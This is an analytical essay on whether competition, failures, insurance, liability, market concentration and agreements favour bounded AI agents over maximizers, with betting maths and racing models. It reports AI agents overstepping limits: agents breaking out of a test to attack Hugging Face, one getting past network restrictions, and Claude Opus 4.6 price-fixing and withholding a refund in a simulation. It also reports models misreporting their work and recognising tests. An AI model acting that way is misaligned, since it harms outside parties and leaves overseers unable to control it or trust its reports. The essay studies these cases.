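An agent told to stop at $3,000 would finish with less money than an equally capable maximizer, but that alone would not show whether it would lose its place in the market. To find out, the experimenters would have to show owners the unpaid refunds as well as the balances, then let them choose which agent to use the following year.

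## Whether costly failures penalize aggressive agents

In the vending simulations, Claude Opus 4.6 made money by fixing prices and withholding a customer's refund, and the game ended before this could cost it anything. In a real business, the same conduct might eventually cost the owner more than it earned. If aggressive agents' failures are costly enough, competition could favor bounded designs even though they earn less in an ordinary year.

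### Betting too much

Suppose a bettor starts with €100 and can repeatedly stake any part of their money on an even-money bet that wins 60% of the time. Staking everything each round maximizes expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round and reaches about €3,800 after 20 rounds. But that average comes entirely from the 1-in-27,000 chance of winning every bet and ending up with more than €100 million, and the bettor is otherwise left with nothing.

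Because gains and losses compound, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the growth factor. For a bettor who always stakes a fraction f, it is

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f).

Growth is highest when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2 and growth of about 2% a round. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956.

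| Stake each round | Growth of expected wealth | Long-run growth | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | €100 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | €450 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% | €749 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% | €78 |
| Everything | 20% | Ruin | €0 |

The bettor who stakes 20% is still a maximizer, but of long-run growth, like the survivors in Easley and colleagues' market. Repeated risk therefore eliminates agents that maximize the wrong quantity, but this need not help agents that limit their optimization. A satisficer that stopped betting once it had €200 would never go broke. But if it then competed with a 20% bettor of equal wealth, its share of their combined wealth would fall from half to 1% in about 230 rounds. Against the same 20% bettor, the same decline would take about 200 rounds for a bettor staking 40% and about 900 for one staking 10%.

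The 10% bettor also has some protection against misjudging the odds. If the true chance of winning is 55%, staking 20% produces no long-run growth, while staking 10% produces about 0.5% a round. Best-of-n sampling showed a similar pattern: stopping at half the best distance kept most of the gain, and going to twice the best distance lost it.

### Which investors survive

Staking 20% on the even-money bet has the same result as putting 60% of one's wealth on a win and 40% on a loss, since the winning side doubles. Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and Market Behavior*, studied a market where investors' bets set the prices. If all investors save at the same rate, the one who divides wealth in this way, in proportion to the true probabilities, ends up with almost everything. An investor who knows the probabilities but has a different attitude to risk can lose to a mistaken rival whose bets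 happen to be closer to those proportions.

Attitudes to risk matter less if investors can also choose how much to save. In *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), Alvaro Sandroni showed that accurate forecasters who are as patient as their rivals can then survive whatever their attitude to risk.

In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) describe a case in which excessive risk-takers prosper. These "noise traders" underestimate how much an asset's returns vary, so they hold too much of it. They still earn higher average returns than rational investors, and as a group they can come to own most of the wealth despite spending more. The model assumes that their trading doesn't affect prices.

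The betting example helps reconcile the two papers. Suppose one bettor understands the risk and dislikes it enough to stake only 10%, while another underestimates it and stakes 20%. The second bettor takes more risk than they would if they understood it, but their wealth grows faster. Excessive risk in this sense leads to ruin only when the stake is well above the one that maximizes growth.

Reckless bettors can also do well as a group while nearly all of them fail. If 1,000 people stake everything in each of ten rounds, only about six will still have money, each with more than €100,000. Together, those six will have about four times as much as 1,000 people who staked 20% each time. An observer who saw only the survivors might conclude that staking everything was the better strategy.

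This depends on the bettors winning or losing independently. A thousand copies of the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. If they always win or lose together, there is a 99.4% chance that every copy is bankrupt after ten rounds. Failures can therefore remove a widely copied design more thoroughly than they remove a varied group of aggressive competitors.

### When a failure counts against a design

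Failures favor bounded designs only if the agent's owner bears the loss without being compensated, the loss comes soon enough to affect the next choice of agent, and it can be traced to the design.

Suppose the cost minimizer saves a manufacturer €70,000 a year, as in the earlier example, but has a 1% chance each year of causing a €10 million loss, perhaps by making an illegal deal with a supplier. The capped agent never causes such a loss. The minimizer's expected loss is €100,000 a year, so a manufacturer that knew the odds and bore the whole loss would choose the capped agent. Relaxing any one of the four conditions could change that choice.

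| Departure from the conditions | What the manufacturer sees |
|---|---|
| Suppliers and the public bear 40% of the loss | An expected loss of €60,000, less than the saving |
| The failure has not happened yet | Only savings for five years, in 95% of cases |
| Managers blame half of the failures on something else | An apparent cost of €50,000 |
| An insurer covers the loss and charges the same premium for both agents | The €70,000 saving and no extra cost |

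Larger failures can provide a weaker incentive. If the minimizer instead had a 0.1% chance each year of causing €400 million in damage, the expected harm would be €400,000 a year. But a manufacturer with €40 million of capital would go bankrupt after losing that much, so its own expected loss would be only €40,000 a year. AI safety researchers are most concerned about failures that could exceed any company's ability to pay.

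A developer can learn about rare failures sooner than its customers. If 1,000 manufacturers use its minimizer, about ten will suffer the €10 million loss each year. The developer then has to decide whether to tell the others, and whether lawsuits or cancelled contracts from the failures cost it enough to justify a redesign.

No well-documented case compares the losses from a bounded agent with those from an otherwise equal maximizer. The cases below are evidence by analogy, and they differ in how many of the four conditions they meet.

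### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares in 2012. On August 1 that year, its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, described what happened in a 2013 order:

1. A technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent out Knight's orders, and missed the eighth.
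2. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old trading function, which was still present on the eighth server.
3. The old function broke customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled them. Years earlier, Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the function no longer knew when to stop.
4. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.
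5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correct servers, which activated the old function on those as well.

Knight met the conditions unusually well. It bore the loss itself, the loss came within an hour, and engineers could trace it to particular lines of code. Large customers temporarily sent their orders elsewhere, and the share price fell by about three-quarters in two days. A group of investors rescued the company with $400 million in exchange for the right to most of its shares. Knight merged with one of those investors, the trading firm Getco, in 2013, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

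A deployment error, not an aggressive objective, caused Knight's collapse. The old function had a bounded aim, since it was supposed to stop once it had filled the order. A capped purchasing agent could fail in the same way if it lost track of the boxes it had already bought. Knight's collapse shows that a market can penalize a failure quickly, but in this case it penalized careless deployment. Getco, which took over the business, was itself a high-frequency trader.

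### Who paid for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were apparently looking for data that would raise their scores. Going beyond an authorized target to get a better score is close to the behavior that bounded aims are meant to prevent. But the attack harmed Hugging Face rather than OpenAI, so this case meets the conditions less well than Knight's.

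Hugging Face had to reconstruct more than 17,000 actions to contain the attack, Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of the agents' actions and give researchers $100 million worth of computing power for defensive work. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when Jacobs wrote. Even paid in cash, $100 million would have been less than a day of OpenAI's revenue at that summer's rate.

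OpenAI did bear some costs. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, it paused reinforcement learning and work on its next Astra model, and slowed its wider development work. These measures may have cost more than Delangue's request, but OpenAI chose them and could decide when to end them.

It was also unclear what the failure showed about the agents' aims. Jacobs notes that some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. A lawsuit over the incident instead alleges that OpenAI caused it by disabling the agents' cyber safeguards and giving them tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A developer that accepted either explanation could keep the agents' objective and build a stronger barrier around them.

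Some of OpenAI's later changes were of this kind. After another agent got past the company's network restrictions, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable systems. It resumed training after cutting off those systems' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

But the July incident also led OpenAI to advertise its models' restraint. It built a test, based on the incident, that measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of OpenAI's September model, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in products, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test was OpenAI's own, though, and the next version of Astra showed how easily the improvement could disappear.

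### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had become worse at staying within its authorized scope and at telling users what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

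According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete, but had also become more likely to carry on without asking permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles.

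A purchasing agent may find that no supplier can meet its €1 ceiling for boxes. If it reports this and stops, it is respecting its limit, but a manager who wanted the boxes may call it lazy. If the developer trains away every early stop, the agent may learn to get under €1 by using someone else's discount code. Customers' complaints about unfinished work could therefore weaken a bounded aim even if no customer asked for a more aggressive agent.

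OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more relevant to bounded aims than most delays are, because staying within a set scope is one form of bounded aim. But the model failed in OpenAI's own tests, before any customer could reject it, so the decision is only an analogy for market selection. OpenAI may have expected customers or regulators to punish a bad release, or it may have held the model back regardless of how they would react.

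On November 17, nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI began selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, instead. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the new model outperformed Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, although it had postponed its stock-market listing until the next year. Holding back GPT-6.1 had evidently not driven away investors or left the company far behind.

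It is less clear that the successor fixed GPT-6.1's problems. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found the new models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported its work inaccurately. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much the successor improved on GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve.

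OpenAI did accept weaker performance for safety in cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company tightened the new models' default limits on cybersecurity requests and acknowledges that this makes them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Like Claude Fable's safeguards, these limits apply to tasks rather than aims. OpenAI also cut Astra's price for developers by 20%, so sales of the new models will not show the effect of the limits alone.

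### Customers, insurers and courts

A failure that harms others can still cost a developer money if customers leave, insurers raise premiums or courts award damages. There is little sign so far that any of these has happened on a large scale.

Business customers did not abandon OpenAI after the July incident, judging by GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable in Ramp's September figures. But Astra was new and very capable, so customers may have bought it despite disliking the incident.

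The best-documented loss of business in 2026 came from a developer keeping limits on how its models could be used. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company was still challenging the designation in court in October. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Such limits on use are only loosely comparable to an agent that stops at a ceiling.

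Hugging Face itself chose a less restricted product to analyze the attack. Commercial AI tools refused to process the code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack, so the company used GLM 5.2, an open model it could run on its own systems. A bounded design could lose customers in the same way if its limits applied where they served no purpose.

Insurance could, in principle, solve the problem of rare failures. An insurer that knew the minimizer had a 1% annual risk of a €10 million loss would charge at least €100,000 a year to cover it. The manufacturer would then pay for the risk from the first year instead of waiting decades for a failure, and the premium would exceed the €70,000 saving.

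But the insurer would have to charge different premiums for different designs, which requires claims data. Suppose 1,000 manufacturers use each type of agent, and the yearly chance of a claim is 1% with a minimizer and 0.5% with a capped agent. The insurer would expect ten claims a year from minimizer users and five from capped-agent users. It would need about two and a half years of claims before that difference exceeded twice its standard error. By then, developers might have replaced both agents' underlying models several times.

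Insurers can also decline to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the loss with the company that caused it, which strengthens the incentive to avoid failures but gives no discount for a safer design. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reports. In that case, victims or governments would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

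Courts have begun to hold companies responsible for their AI systems, though for small sums. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Damages that small are unlikely to change how companies design agents.

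The suit over the Hugging Face incident could have a larger effect. A New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed it in California on September 29. LASST argues that OpenAI broke the state's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, and that the attack forced the nonprofit to divert staff and money. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

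LASST is asking for an order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorization, including through its agents. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped this would lead the whole industry to change how it develops agents. LASST is not seeking damages, and Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, is not a party to the case, so a victory would not repay it. The order could influence design more directly than a fine would, but OpenAI could comply by improving containment without changing its agents' objectives.

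A California law signed in 2025 bars companies from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own. This helps connect a failure to the AI's developer or owner, but whoever sues still has to prove the rest of the case.

### Whether buyers punish unsafe agents

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is more confident that competition will penalize unsafe agents. In September 2026 he wrote, "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also predicted that any lab that neglected alignment would fall behind (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*).

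Zuckerberg's example was Meta's own Muse, an AI agent it delayed for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to wait. He wrote that the delay was right "for people and for us", which is what we would expect if buyers reward safe products. But the delay is evidence only about a release date, and a company might also delay an agent because it doesn't work well yet.

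Zuckerberg's argument is plausible for failures that hurt the customer. A manufacturer whose agent orders five years' worth of boxes will probably replace it. The objection is that third parties bear much of the harm, and that an agent can be perfectly aligned with its user while harming others. When the cost minimizer holds a supplier to a misprinted price, the manufacturer gets very cheap boxes and the supplier takes the loss. The supplier can refuse to deal with that manufacturer again, but it has no subscription to the agent that it could cancel.

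LASST makes a similar point about developers, though not in answer to Zuckerberg. Its complaint calls "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions an unfair business practice. OpenAI was running the test for its own purposes, so Hugging Face was not a customer who could switch to a safer test.

Zuckerberg's answer to harm to third parties is that companies can be liable if their systems cause it, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. Liability strengthens his case but makes it depend on courts as well as buyers. The victim has to discover the harm, identify the agent responsible and sue a company that can afford to pay.

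Customers can punish only the failures they find out about. If a purchasing agent reports that it bought boxes at 88 cents but leaves out the supplier's threat to sue, the manager will give it a good rating and probably renew the contract. An agent that reported the threat might get a worse rating for the same purchase.

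## How concentration among frontier developers affects the pressure on them

When managers renew the agent with the better invoices, the developer of the capped agent loses sales. Whether that developer can keep the cap and stay competitive depends partly on its rivals, but the number of rivals is a poor measure of the pressure on it. Suppose two developers sell equally good purchasing agents and each has half the market. Either could win many of the other's customers by dropping a price cap that managers dislike. Now suppose one developer has 60% of the market because its agent is far better at finding suppliers, and four rivals have 10% each. The leader has more competitors than either developer in the first case, but it could keep the cap and still sell the best agent.

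### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares:

HHI = m₁² + m₂² + … + mₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. The market with two evenly matched developers scores 5,000 and the market with the strong leader scores 4,000, so in this example developers face more pressure in the more concentrated market.

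Vercel routes traffic between software developers and AI models, and it publishes unusually detailed figures on AI firms' shares of that traffic. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) covers July 2026 but omits some smaller firms' shares, so the index below is a range.

| Vercel's gateway, July 2026 | By spending | By tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65.1% | 29.8% |
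| Four open-weight developers, including DeepSeek | 8.6% | 36% |
| HHI | about 4,450 to 4,860 | about 1,800 to 2,050 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | about 2 | about 5 |

Anthropic's share of spending alone adds 4,238 to the index. The next three frontier developers had about 24% between them, which adds between 190 and 570, depending on how they divided it. Under the American merger guidelines published in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The index is well above that level when measured by spending and just above it when measured by tokens.

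The two results differ because Anthropic's tokens cost, on average, 4.4 times as much as other developers' tokens. Spending better indicates which developers can afford to keep a design that sells badly, while token counts come closer to measuring how much work agents with a given aim do.

Shares based on user counts don't fit the formula, because many teams use several models at once and the shares add up to more than 100%. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that four Anthropic models were each used by between 18% and 26% of teams in October. Users also differ widely in how much they spend. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) attributes 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue to 1% of businesses. The median firm in its data spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, compared with about $10,200 among the top 1%.

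The result also depends on which firms are counted in the market. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to the headline of The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. That share implies a concentration index of at least 3,960, but the figure excludes Google, which is not a start-up.

Shares can also change quickly. Anthropic took 64% of the gateway's spending in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, but only about 32% in the November figures in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines*. At 32%, its contribution to the index drops to about 1,000. A change in Vercel's methods may explain part of the fall. Vercel's data also cover only its own traffic, valued at list prices, and customers buy a great deal directly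 from developers.

### A race to be first

In the best-known model of an AI race, the leader's margin can matter more than the number of rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
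2. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
3. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the others.

At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

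Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops cutting when s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half and five teams choose one-fifth.

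Armstrong and his coauthors also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster at full enmity:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 8 | 5 teams, µ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
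| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

Having more teams usually increases the danger. The exception is the middle row at µ = 8, where teams know only their own capability, because only weak teams take risks there and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model. If e falls to 0.5 in the top row at µ = 1, the risk drops from 50% to zero with two teams and from 80% to 60% with five. Information usually raises the risk, because a leader that can see a close rival cuts its precautions, but it can lower the risk when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if teams know only their own capability and 42% if they know everyone's.

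Frontier developers are probably closest to the bottom row, since benchmarks and sales reveal roughly who is ahead. In that case the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the runner-up:

s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by the size of the lead. The leader cuts its own safety to the point where that extra risk would cancel the runner-up's benefit from winning. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 whether it has one rival or twenty. Additional teams increase the danger only because they tend to narrow the lead, which averages µ/3 with two teams and µ/6 with five.

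The model is about precautions during development, so it applies to bounded aims only by analogy. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas a real developer that comes second still has customers and can try again with its next version. And only the winner can cause a disaster in the model, so the risk depends only on how careful the winner is. In a real market, a small developer can sell a reckless agent even if the leader sells a careful one.

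Some readers have questioned whether developers must give up safety to gain speed. A comment in *AI arms race*, on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers will need some kinds of safety to make their systems effective at all. To allow for this, suppose each unit of safety reduces speed by only k units. The first formula then becomes s = µ ÷ (k × e × n), and halving k raises s as much as halving the number of teams. The same commenter proposed adding a regulator. If the winner had to pay a fine of 1 − s, five teams with µ and e at 1 would choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2.

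### Prices, open models and fixed bills

Falling prices reduce what a developer can charge if it has little or no lead. TechCentral.ie reports that, according to the investment research company Morningstar, the price of processing a fixed amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, halving about every four months. If a limit on an agent's aim put it four months behind the best agent in performance, about as far as open models trail closed ones, its maker might have to sell it for half the best agent's price.

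Average prices are less reliable evidence of pressure. The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models. Vercel found that it would have stayed about flat with June's mix of models. Anthropic has cut some prices and still has large margins. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the prospectus that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier.

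Open models' share of tokens on the gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), and to 71% in September, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Their share of spending, which matters more to the leading developers' revenue, stayed below 4% from April to June, then reached 8.6% in July, 14% in August and about 23% in September. Most of July's growth came from Moonshot and Z.ai, whose newest models cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's, so open models were no longer competing only for the cheapest work.

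Some large companies outside Vercel are also switching to open models. The telecommunications company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year, Infostart reports. AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and adapts the models with its own data. As open models spread, the survival of bounded designs depends more on the choices of many customers like AT&T and less on those of a few developers.

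Fixed costs increase the pressure to keep selling. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business performs. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 if all the capacity arrives on time, according to the prospectus passage in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Three months of those payments would have taken 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A company with flexible costs can shrink if a bounded design sells poorly, but Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips and servers.

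Revenue also has to grow a lot to cover these bills. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. In October, Ramp's business customers increased their token spending by only 0.5% at Anthropic and 2.1% at OpenAI. One month doesn't establish a trend, but a developer with these commitments can't comfortably wait years for customers to appreciate a cap.

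### Cash and control

Anthropic has unusually large reserves. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it by the time of the prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash at the end of June. At the third quarter's pace, a cap that reduced revenue by 5% would cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion a year, and $131 billion would cover that loss for nearly 40 years. But Anthropic has already agreed to pay more than three times its reserves for computing, so it can't spend the whole amount on an unpopular design.

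OpenAI seems to have had less room, at least in 2025, when it had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to accounts reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A developer losing money at that rate has to satisfy investors as well as customers. Market shares alone would not show this difference between the two companies.

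Investors also have less control over Anthropic than over most public companies. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders can therefore keep an unprofitable limit even if ordinary shareholders object. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*).

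The trust may protect safety less than its role suggests. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, although it can replace the directors who could. Mowshowitz thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety, and he notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Founder control does not favor caution in particular, either. The Straits Times reports that Meta for years resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns. Founder control protected Meta's leaders from shareholders who wanted more restraint. Anthropic's founders could use the same protection to keep a cap or to remove one that shareholders liked.

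### Customers who leave easily but pay for the best

The difficulty of switching models probably gives developers only modest protection from competition, at least where customers buy through a gateway. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. Clubic reports that six in ten teams that replaced a model chose one from a different developer. But it also notes that easy switching is the gateway's main attraction, so its users are probably less loyal than most.

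Customers who buy through a large cloud provider may have more reason to stay. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 and collected the payments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A manufacturer that already has a contract with Amazon can add Anthropic's models without finding a new supplier. But Amazon and Google also sell competing models, which gives these two rivals some influence over Anthropic's access to customers.

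*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. This doesn't show that customers are loyal, because the figure could be this high even if many had left. If customers who accounted for half of the earlier spending had left, total spending would still have grown ninefold if the rest spent 18 times as much as before.

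Demand for a model can also recover without its old customers. When Claude Fable 5 came back in July after a three-week suspension, its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to the earlier level, though nine in ten of the teams using it that month had never used it before. Anthropic regained the volume because new customers wanted the model's capabilities, so a withdrawal need not ruin a strong product.

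Customers are also willing to pay a high price for leading models. GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but within two days of reaching the gateway it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models. This eases the pressure on developers to cut prices but increases the pressure to perform. A developer can charge a premium as long as customers think its agent is the best, so a bounded aim that visibly lowers performance puts the premium at risk. Customers might not notice a cap on cardboard prices in a general-purpose model, but they probably would notice a bound that lowered its scores on difficult programming tasks.

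### One developer, several designs

A developer can do well while one of its products fails. Claude Fable 5's share of all spending on the gateway fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and more of its users moved to Anthropic's own Opus 5, which cost about half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic's total share fell by only about one percentage point. Neither model was a bounded version of the other, so this is evidence by analogy, but it shows that competition can remove most of a design's sales without much harm to its developer.

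The same could happen to a developer that sold both capped and uncapped purchasing agents. If customers moved to the uncapped version, the developer would keep their business whether or not it went on selling the capped one. A small company that sold only capped agents would lose those customers.

A dominant developer can also eliminate a bounded design by choice, without first losing customers. Suppose capped agents are the default, and each developer has a 20% chance of dropping the cap in a given year. If one developer supplies the whole market, there is a 20% chance that every agent loses its cap that year. If five equal developers decide independently, the expected share of the market that loses its cap is still 20%, but the chance that all five drop it in the same year is about 1 in 3,000. Competition makes their decisions less independent, because the first developer to remove its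 cap may take customers from the others and give them a reason to follow.

### How much concentration would help

The HHI doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is, so no value of it guarantees that the leader can adopt a bounded design and stay ahead. The lead has to be larger than the loss in performance from the design. If a cap reduces performance by as much as the best developers gain in a month, a leader that is two months ahead can adopt it and still have the best agent, but a leader that is two weeks ahead would fall behind.

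Bounded designs would therefore probably do best with one clear leader that wanted to keep them, plus one or two smaller developers that also sold them. The smaller developers would preserve the design if the leader changed its mind. Two evenly matched frontier developers would be worse for bounded designs, even though a market with an HHI of 5,000 counts as very concentrated. With dozens of developers, complete elimination would be less likely, but most of the developers would have little cash to keep selling a design that customers disliked.

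Armstrong and his coauthors suggest encouraging teams to merge, which reduces the number of competitors and perhaps the enmity between them. Outside their model, a merger might be unlawful, and it also removes an independent source of designs and a rival that customers could turn to. Customers would probably pay more, since the pressure that makes developers drop limits also makes them lower prices. A flaw in the dominant agent would affect most of the market at once.

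A large lead also gives a developer the same freedom whatever it believes about safety. It could use that lead to sell a capped agent, raise its profits or sell a maximizer whose disputes mostly hurt other people. Customers who objected would have no equally good agent to buy instead.

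## Whether agreements and standards can protect bounded designs

A developer without a large lead could still keep a cap on its agents if its rivals agreed to keep theirs. But each would be tempted to defect, or break the agreement, because the first to sell an uncapped purchasing agent could take the others' customers. Whether the agreement lasts depends on how much a defector gains, how soon the others find out, and how much the defector cares about the profits it loses afterwards.

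### When keeping an agreement pays

Suppose two developers agree to sell only capped purchasing agents. While both comply, each makes a quarterly profit of R = 3, in units of €100 million. If one secretly drops its cap, it makes T = 5 because it wins some of the other's customers. If both drop their caps, neither has an advantage, they compete harder on price, and each makes P = 1. Suppose also that each developer keeps its cap until it catches the other without one, then permanently switches to selling uncapped agents.

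A developer values next quarter's profit at a fraction δ of the same profit now, and economists call δ the discount factor. Complying forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A defector that stays hidden for k quarters collects T in each of them and P in every later quarter. Complying pays at least as well if

δᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

If the other developer notices after one quarter, k is 1 and δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5 in this example. With δ at 0.9, the agreement survives a delay of six quarters, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not seven, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Complying yields a total discounted profit of 30, compared with 28.7 for defecting unnoticed for six quarters and 30.9 for seven.

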